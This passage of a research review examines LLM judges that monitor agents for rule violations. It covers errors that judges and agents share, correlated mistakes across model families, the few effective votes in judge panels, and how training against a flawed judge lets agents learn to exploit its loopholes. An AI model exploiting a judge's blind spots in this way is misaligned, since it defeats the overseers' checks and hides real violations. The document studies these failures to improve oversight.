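The judge would also miss 46 of the 100 violations if 40 came from misreadings it shared with the agent and it missed a tenth of the other 60. A correlation of this size is plausible, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges, although an agent and its judge could differ more or less than two judges do.

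The last row shows the water rule when the agent's only violations are third touches and the judge's only mistake is to allow them, so the developer sees no violations.

A less accurate judge can be the better choice if its errors are independent of the agent's. A judge with $q=0.15$ and no correlation would miss 15 violations instead of 46, but it would raise 135 false alarms. However, Gorbett and colleagues point out that a judge that differs more from the agent may make so many more errors that the two share no fewer of them.

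A developer cannot tell from the verdicts alone how many errors a judge and an agent share. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept the first claim and reject the second, they share an error. But two models that are both right about such a pair also accept one claim and reject the other, so the developer must know which claim is true to tell the two cases apart. An error is detectable without that knowledge if a model accepts both claims, because one of them must be false.

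The same reasoning applies to the water rule. If the agent stops at three touches and the judge flags the fourth, the record looks just as it would if the rule said "at most three". Someone has to establish independently what the rule means to tell a shared misreading from a correct one.

### Common components

An agent and its judge can share errors because they share parts, because they learned from the same data or teacher, or because the agent learned from the judge. The grid-world systems described earlier share parts by design.

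In Lou and colleagues' method, the judge, the policy and the network that forecasts future costs all use the same embedding of the condensed rule. If GPT-3.5 condensed "avoid burning and poisonous hazards" to "avoid burning hazards", the policy would receive no information about the poisonous ones, and the judge would have no basis for flagging them.

Dong and colleagues use two copies of TTCT's encoders. One stays fixed and acts as the judge. The other summarizes the rule and the run so far for the policy, and training adjusts it slightly. The copies start out identical, so if the encoder miscounts the touches, agent and judge both start with the same wrong count. Training can later change the policy's copy, but it does so in response to costs from the fixed copy, which would contain the same miscount.

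But a shared component doesn't have to produce a shared error, because the policy learns from feedback what each embedding means. Lou and colleagues tested the encoder's roles in the judge and the policy separately. They replaced their pre-trained encoder with an LSTM, an older type of network that had not been trained on large text collections, and gave it the same ten rounds of tuning. The judge's verdicts became very poor, and training on them collapsed. But when the researchers kept the LSTM as the policy's encoder and supplied true costs, the agents performed strongly.

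Independent feedback can make up for a poor encoding of the rule. The policy only needed the LSTM encoder to give different rules different embeddings, and it learned how to behave under each one from the true costs. The judge needed more from the encoder, because it had to match each rule with descriptions of violations.

The experiment provides less evidence about hidden errors. Lou and colleagues could see the violations because they logged true costs for every agent, including agents trained on predicted costs. The failure also ruined the reward, which any developer would notice. A judge that allowed one more touch than the rule permits would probably raise the reward, because the agent could take more shortcuts.

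A language model that judges its own work shares every component with the agent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, the analysis found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

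Choosing a model that applies a concept the same way when it writes and when it reviews may not keep shared errors from going undetected. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this kind of consistency in ten models and compared it with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them. Ten models are too few to establish why, but the result is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence of safety.

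### Common training data and teachers

Models from different companies can also share a misreading, because they learn from overlapping text and one may have learned from the other's outputs. For example, Zeng and colleagues trained small judges on Gemini's verdicts, and those judges would probably share some errors with any agent that had also learned from Gemini's outputs.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on related data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each respond to 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each model's responses. The three large models then judged these trained copies against one another.

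GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each favoured their own student. On average, a judge gave its own student a win rate 24 per cent above the mean of the two judges' rates for one of the smaller models, and 28 per cent above it for the other. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so a teacher does not always favour its student.

These judges compared the overall quality of answers, so the bias may have more to do with style than with the meaning of rules. The bias was stronger on subjective questions, which suggests that it affects soft constraints such as "keep a professional tone" more than numerical limits.

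*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which is closer to the problem of missed violations, used one model as a judge by marking other models' multiple-choice answers against its own. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen the same one, which made models weaker than the judge look more accurate than they were.

### Errors learned from the judge

An agent can also acquire the misreading in training if the judge never penalises the third touch. Even a language model that understood the rule correctly at first could learn to touch water three times if that brought more reward.

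Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that models trained on arithmetic learned to produce the kinds of wrong answer that a faulty checker accepted. A review of such experiments, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce the error.

The correlation in the formula can therefore rise during training, and so can the judge's error rate. Suppose that 1 run in 100 contains exactly three touches before training, and 29 in 100 do afterwards. The judge's error rate rises from 1 to 29 per cent although the judge has not changed, so an accuracy figure from the start of training would be badly out of date.

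### When the shared misreading is too strict

Agent and judge might instead both read "less than three" as "less than two". The agent touches water only once and takes detours where it could have crossed water again. It breaks no rule, and the judge raises no false alarm because no run contains a second touch. Both $p$ and $q$ are zero, and even a touch counter would give the same verdict on every run.

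The only harm is lost reward, which a developer might notice by comparing the agent with one trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues may have observed a mild case of this in their cautious agents, which sometimes broke fewer rules than agents trained on true costs.

How much reward the agent loses depends on whether it can reach its goal another way. When the checker used by Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers in one format, the models stopped using that format. They learned more slowly but reached about the same final accuracy. An agent has no such alternative if its only path to a key crosses water twice.

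An overly strict reading of a rule is also safe only if doing less is safe. Suppose an assistant and its judge both apply the rule "do not share medical details without consent" even in an emergency. The assistant might then not tell a paramedic about a patient's allergy, and the judge would approve.

### Can a related judge still catch careless slips?

Some violations don't come from misreading the rule. An agent may know that the limit is two touches but lose count in a long run. A judge from the same model family could well notice this, because it checks the finished record against that one rule. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the judge catches 54 of the 60 violations that do not come from a shared misreading.

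Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide some support for this argument. They tested 37 models as solvers and checkers of problems, and measured how much more often an answer was correct if the checker had accepted it:

$$\text{gain}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})-P(\text{correct}).$$

Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic and school mathematics, where checking an answer is often easier than finding it. They were smaller for factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Counting touches in a finished run is like checking a Sudoku solution. Knowing whether "less than three" includes three is more like answering a factual question, because a judge that doesn't know can't learn it by looking at the run more carefully.

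The models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Whether the checker came from the same family or a different one, it accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the solver's.

A separate tester can find mistakes. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a simulation that matched a known solution almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra, which could run the program but not read its source code, tested it under other conditions and found failures. Its feedback led Fable to correct two errors in the calculations, and the final version passed the independent checks. The study did not test one model in both roles, so it is unclear how much it helped that the tester came from a different developer.

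*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, but with weaker records. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. Planted errors are not the model's own misreadings, so the test may overstate how well same-model reviews work.

Related judges may become less useful as agents get better at checking themselves. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that this self-checking is why the stronger models gained so little from checking their own work again.

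If self-checking removed 50 of the 60 slips in the earlier example, the agent would break the rule 50 times instead of 100. The judge would catch 9 of the 10 remaining slips and none of the 40 shared misreadings, so its recall would fall from 54 to 18 per cent.

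## How often do different models make the same mistakes, and do panels of judges help?

A developer worried about shared errors can use a judge from a different company than the agent's, or have several judges vote. Both remedies assume that different models make different mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models' answers to the same questions, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing how an agent and a judge read the same rule.

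### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. On Helm, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce a match about 33 per cent of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

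Some of this excess probably comes from the questions, because test writers include wrong options meant to tempt. But that doesn't explain why some pairs match much more often than others. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's match rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. Under the study's regression, if two models from different companies were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would match on about 74 per cent of their joint errors. Coming from the same company would add only two points. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, matched on 99.9 per cent, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

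These matches are why weaker models look better than they are when a judge marks answers against its own, as described earlier. The full distortion is

$$\text{measured accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=P(\text{both wrong, same answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own. It gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them. The judge credits the model with those 9 answers and rejects the 5 correct answers it gave where the judge was wrong, so the model appears to score 64. Now take a stronger model that gets 90 right. It and the judge are both wrong on 8 questions and give the same wrong answer on 5 of them. The model gains 5 points and loses 12, so it appears to score 83. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap between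 their scores from the judge is 19.

On Helm, judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. A company using such a judge to compare a new agent with an old one could therefore underestimate how much the new one has improved.

### Are better models more alike?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with a measure of similarity:

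$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but made independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right would agree on $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2/3\approx0.65$ of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, not only its top choice. For two judges that give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal error rates, the simple version equals the error correlation $\rho$ in the joint-error formula.

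The researchers had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since a model that resembles a good judge is probably accurate too. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B ranked a smaller model from its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, above the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B. It marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama 51.

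Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They can still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two models each err on 30 per cent of cases, with a correlation of 0.3. They err together on about 15 per cent of cases. If their successors each err on 10 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, they err together on only 5.5 per cent. The second model is a slightly less useful check than before, catching 45 per cent of the first model's errors instead of 49, but far fewer errors go uncaught.

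### Does a judge from another company help?

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but only slightly reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9 against 8.4 per cent.

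Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so model family is a poor guide to choosing a pair. Testing the pair on labelled cases would be much more informative. On average, the less accurate model in a pair disagreed with only about two-fifths of the other's errors, so comparing their answers would have missed the remaining three-fifths.

Using a judge from a different company may still remove some favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied panels that choose between pairs of answers and found that judges from all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family.

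### Judges that work differently

A judge that isn't an ordinary chatbot might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They are TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The paper compares them with three inexpensive language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

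Every judge received the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a written criterion, taken from nine test sets with human labels. Two of the sets consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chatbot's medical reply shows a required behaviour. In the other seven, the judge mostly grades the text on an ordered scale, such as one for the grammar of a learner's essay.

When the language models judged one criterion at a time, they cost 29 to 357 times as much as the decision models, Jev and the Decider. Jev was still significantly less accurate than the language models in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and the Decider in only 5. But on all seven graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

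To see whether the models also made the same mistakes, the researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on every graded set, 84 per model, and looked up the three language models' answers to the same questions. The language models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 answers (96.0 per cent) and the Decider's in 218 of 252 (86.5 per cent).

Strict judges would often agree even if they reacted to each text independently. The researchers therefore counted how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human label. Those rates predict repeat rates of 50.3 per cent for Jev and 47.9 per cent for the Decider. Shared strictness therefore explains a little over half of the repeats, and the rest depend on something in the particular text.

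Using stronger models made little difference. Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8 per cent of Jev's confident errors and 79.8 per cent of the Decider's. However, confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeat rate exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the test set.

The learners' essays were an exception for the Decider, because the language models repeated its confident errors there no more often than expected. But all 36 of the models' answers in those cases were wrong, and 20 were even further below the human grade than the Decider's.

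### Why passing on uncertain cases gains so little

In a *cascade*, a cheap judge handles every case and passes the ones where its confidence is low to a more expensive judge. This should work well if the cheap judge is wrong less often when its confidence is higher, which was true of both decision models on most test sets.

The cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps than the expensive judge would make on them. Suppose each judge errs on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the cheap one keeps 600, errs on 60 of them, and passes the rest to the expensive one. If the expensive judge's errors were unrelated to which cases are easy for the cheap one, it would err on about 120 of those 600. The cascade would then make 60 fewer errors than the expensive judge alone, raising accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent. But if the same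 cases are easy for both judges, the expensive one might err on only 65 of the 600. The cascade would then make only five fewer errors, raising accuracy to 80.5 per cent.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results look like the second case. With the inexpensive language models as the second judge, no cascade beat the best single judge on its test set by more than 2.7 points. Even that figure uses the confidence cutoff that worked best on the test cases themselves. In its best cascade on each graded set, Jev kept and correctly judged at most 14 cases that the second judge would have got wrong. The Decider's cascades gained no more than 1.7 points, mainly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets and had little to gain from a weaker second judge.

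Cascades saved money. In the main experiment, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much as that model on seven of the nine sets when Jev judged first, and on six when the Decider did. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts was no better for accuracy and never significantly beat the most accurate of those judges.

### Is the judge wrong, or is the rule incomplete?

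Rao and Callison-Burch don't conclude that the judges misread the criteria. They offer several other explanations, which their data can't separate.

The human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria don't mention. They worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read criteria that the researchers had rewritten. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than the raters, which could happen if the raters had learned to overlook small faults. Unstated conventions can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because one version of the Decider read the same text and matched the essay grades 51.0 per cent of the time, about as often as individual human raters matched the consensus of the others (51.4 per cent).

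The judges may also have read the wording too literally, given top grades too rarely, or learned the same habits from similar training data. The Decider's training code uses a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna to label some examples. Many of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong. Of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes on test sets with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters had disagreed.

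The researchers suggest giving untrained people exactly the text that the judges read. If those people give the same "wrong" grades, the criteria are incomplete. Written rules can also be incomplete. Suppose everyone at a shop knows that "no refunds after 30 days" still allows store credit, but nobody has written that down. Judge models from ten companies could all flag the same permitted credit, and their agreement would not show that it broke the shop's rules.

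### How many votes are nine judges worth?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much a panel of judges helps with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Judging violations is a similar task, in which the first text is a record of behaviour and the second is "the agent broke the rule". The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three collections (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI). Every item also had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct.

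The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges whose average would be as noisy as that of the real panel. If the errors of $k$ judges have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation $\varphi$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\varphi\big].$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

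$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges are equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)=9/4.128\approx2.18$ independent votes. Five judges would be equivalent to about 1.95. As $k$ grows, $n$ approaches $1/\varphi$, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, five votes from a Qwen3 judge are worth barely more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax judge about 1.3. Predictions of the repeated votes' accuracy were typically off by about one percentage point when they accounted for these correlations, and by eight or nine when they assumed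 independence.

Because the panel has few effective votes, its accuracy is disappointing. The next table compares the nine-judge majority with the best single judge and with two ways of weighting the votes. The last column simulates judges that keep their own error patterns, at three levels of item difficulty, but err independently of one another. In the fourth test, RewardBench, judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. All figures are percentages correct.

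| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Weighted by accuracy | Weighted by estimated reliability | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while the simulation predicts fewer than one. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, but 29 of those verdicts (9.1 per cent) were wrong, so unanimity does not prove that a verdict is correct.

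Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Changing the wording, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the output had almost no effect. The three most correlated pairs, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60, each combined judges from different companies, so sharing a company did not predict which judges erred together.

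### Why reweighting the votes barely helped

Weighting judges by accuracy works when some are much better than others. On MNLI, all nine judges had error rates between 28 and 36 per cent, so their weights were nearly equal and the weighted vote was almost the same as the unweighted one. Weighting also can't correct the result on an item that every judge gets wrong.

The fourth column of figures uses the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, without using correct labels. If several judges make the same mistake, the method overrates them and underrates a lone judge who is right. It lowered accuracy on MNLI and raised it slightly on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose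 errors overlapped, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7 to 94.1 per cent but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2, so a developer couldn't rely on it to improve accuracy.

Removing judges sometimes worked better than reweighting them. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, probably because Gemini's errors largely duplicated those of Claude and GPT-4o.

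### Do newer models make better panels?

Most of the nine judges now have much stronger successors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three entailment collections with 32 newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. They don't report the average correlations, but these can be calculated from the effective votes with the formula.

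| Collection | Nine older judges: correlation | Nine older judges: votes | 32 newer judges: correlation | 32 newer judges: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 1.97 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 2.23 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 2.00 |

The larger and newer panel is worth slightly fewer votes than the old one. This fits the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, but the new panel also contains up to five models from one company, and their similarity to each other could have raised the average. On a separate test of judging whether online comments are toxic, a different panel of 32 judges was worth 1.7 votes.

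The count also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li asked how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion on each item as closely as the 32 judges do. The expected squared error of $m$ people is $J/m$, where the constant $J$ depends on how divided people are. A panel with squared error $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore equivalent to $J/\mathcal{E}$ people, which came to between 2.3 and 3.8. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion are, gave 4.2 to 6.5 people. A developer who only wants correct verdicts should probably use the lowest count, since variety by itself doesn't make the majority right.

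*RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges that scored chatbot answers. At those levels, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes. In that study, the gains from adding judges flattened out at about three.

### What panels are good for

A panel can be useful even when its best member is more accurate, because a developer without labelled cases doesn't know which member is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on MNLI, so the majority vote was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random. According to *Nine Judges*, an earlier study recommended panels because it had compared them with the average judge.

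Independence is also too strict a standard for disputed items. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had majority support among people, and on average about 35 per cent of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. The study estimates that ten people would be worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these collections, so human panels would also fall well short of their nominal size, though by much less than the models. Disputed items don't fully explain the models' shortfall, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least four in five people agreed.

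Panels can do well when the question is clearer. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether a product's description supports a stated fact, such as its colour. The study combined seven models at Amazon with three prompts each, for 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but its majority agreed with the final labels 95.0 per cent of the time, and no single judge did better. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is partly circular, because they accepted a label without review whenever the panel agreed with the program that had generated it.

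An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. None of the 12 were among the 100 labels with a unanimous vote, though finding no errors in 100 labels is still compatible with an error rate of about 3 per cent. Mixing models helped more than mixing prompts. Three models with one prompt each scored 91.8 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts.

A panel's membership matters more than its size. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points across four tests. These replacements ranked between 11th and 32nd in accuracy, but a weaker judge that made different errors helped more than a stronger one that repeated the panel's mistakes. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would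 probably be smaller.

A *learned jury* picks new judges for each case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a separate model for each of ten judges to predict, from features of the text such as length, topic and readability, whether that judge's score would be close to a human expert's. The system then chose the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averaged their scores, weighted by that reliability. Its scores followed the experts' rankings more closely than those of any single judge or fixed panel tested.

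The method needs human scores for training, and the researchers tested it on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, not on rules. If all ten judges wrongly accept a third touch of water under a limit of "less than three", the method will still choose the least unreliable of them. Its predictions might be more useful for finding such cases, since a low predicted score for every judge would be a good reason to ask a person.

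### Evidence from outside the panel

For serious violations, a developer could ignore the majority and send a case to a person whenever any judge flags it. Only violations that every judge misses would then get through. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small models all missed the same error, using true statements in which a number or a name had been altered. All three accepted an altered number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and an altered name 18.1 times as often. A system that looks for disagreement between judges cannot catch these cases, because the judges agree.

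When the same three judges also received a trusted reference text, they no longer made any unanimous mistakes in the main tests. This is close to a best case, because the judges are small and several generations old, and the references were always correct and relevant. But it suggests that better information can remove errors that more judges would not. A rule's author could do something similar by adding an example, such as "the third touch is a violation", which should help more than an extra judge if the rule is open to misreading. In the negation test, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers, so having both on a panel would have added nothing.

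Outside evidence also needs enough weight to change the panel's verdict. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one vote on panels that judged computer code with the result of running the code's tests. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on cases the panel had decided by a single vote. On all other cases the gain was exactly zero, because one changed vote can't overturn a larger majority. A touch counter that joined eight mistaken judges as a ninth voter would lose eight to one, so a reliable program should overrule the panel instead of casting one vote on it.

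## What happens when an agent is trained against a flawed judge?

An agent can learn a judge's mistakes in training, so the violations the judge misses become more common. The judge's recall on the trained agent can then fall far below its recall on the original test.

### How training selects missed violations

Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

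1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. The judge scores each attempt.
3. A program compares each score with the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the agent with the water rule can fetch a key in two ways. A detour touches water twice and earns a reward of 0.5 because it is slow. A shortcut touches water three times and earns 1, because the judge wrongly allows the third touch. The agent also sometimes blunders into a fourth touch, which the judge flags, and earns nothing. A simplified update multiplies the probability $p_i$ of each behaviour by one plus its reward $r_i$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

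$$p_i'=\frac{p_i(1+r_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1+r_j)}.$$

| Updates | Detour | Shortcut (missed) | Fourth touch (flagged) | True violation rate | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 22.2% | 2.8% | 25.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 64.8% | 34.1% | 1.1% | 35.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 68.9% | 0.1% | 69.0% | 0.1% |

The violation rate that the judge reports falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, while the true rate more than triples. The judge's recall would approach zero even if the shortcut earned no more reward than the detour, because training removes only the violations that the judge catches. In that case, the agent would end up taking the shortcut in about 11 per cent of runs.

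*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also treats training as a kind of natural selection, but with random judge errors. In that model, wrong answers die out as long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. The judge in the example meets this condition at the start, since it passes every permitted run and only half of the violations. But its errors aren't random, because it passes the third touch every time.

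Egashira and colleagues observed a similar loss of recall with a checker that accepted arithmetic answers close to the correct one. By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly all of the model's wrong answers. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. This lowered the checker's initial error rate but gave worse final results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A judge that is more accurate at the start of training can therefore produce a worse agent.

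### Which loophole does the agent exploit first?

An agent can't learn to exploit a loophole that it never stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the first loophole an agent would exploit from its *exposure*, the expected number of times per training step that the agent produces the pattern and the judge passes it:

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot p\cdot a.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is how often the agent produces the pattern, and $a$ is how often the judge accepts it.

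Researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with a reference. Some of these judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model almost never wrote these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted 14 patterns in its earlier training data at different rates. The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, a measure that combines how often the judge accepted a pattern with how often the model produced it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited pattern in only six of those runs, and the model's own frequency alone in two.

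The model exploited loopholes only on hard problems. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so if only one of eight attempts passes, it gets a boost of about 2.5. If seven of the eight pass, each passing attempt gets about 0.35. Exploiting a loophole therefore brings the largest boost on problems that the agent rarely solves by permitted means.

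By this measure, a misreading shared by agent and judge is more dangerous than a strange string of symbols. The water agent initially takes the shortcut in one attempt in ten, and the judge always passes it. With 256 attempts per step, as in the study, that is about 26 rewarded violations per step. If the odd strings had not been planted, they would have produced fewer than 0.03 per step, even if the judge had accepted them all. In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues did not see the agent exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92, although that threshold may not apply to other tasks.

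### Higher reward, lower test scores

Zeng and colleagues found that language-model judges overlook many violations, and also tested how such judges affect training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B only on hard constraints, scored by a program, and another only on soft constraints, scored by Qwen3-32B. The soft-only model received higher reward during training but did worse on tests. On IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, it scored 77.8 per cent, compared with 80.8 for the hard-only model and 72.5 for the untrained model, so training with the flawed judge still helped.

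The researchers repeated the comparison with three other starting models and four more benchmarks. The hard-only model won 17 of the 20 comparisons, lost two and tied one. They conclude that the soft-only models had learned to exploit the judge's biases.

But the two kinds of constraint may teach different things. The higher training reward could mean that the soft constraints were easier to satisfy. IFEval also tests only rules that a program can check, the kind the hard-only model was trained on. The hard-only model also scored higher on CFBench, which includes soft constraints, but only by 49 to 47. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on one category of soft constraint at a time, the CFBench scores ranged from 45 to 50. Training on style or structure alone gave 50, slightly more than training on hard constraints.

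A separate comparison is better evidence that the judge matters, because it kept the kinds of constraint the same. With Qwen3-32B judging the soft constraints, the trained model scored 79.5 on IFEval and 49 on CFBench. With the study's small specialised judges, it scored 82.8 and 54. Better judging therefore seems to produce better models. However, the lower scores don't show that the model trained with Qwen3-32B exploited the judge, since random errors also slow learning. A clearer test would train two models on the same hard constraints, one scored by a program and the other by a language model. If only the second model's reward rose while its true compliance stopped improving, the judge would be the cause.

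### Do judges that reason resist exploitation?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that score directly. The researchers treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores it gave responses, from 0 to 9. They then trained three language models against those judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' responses.

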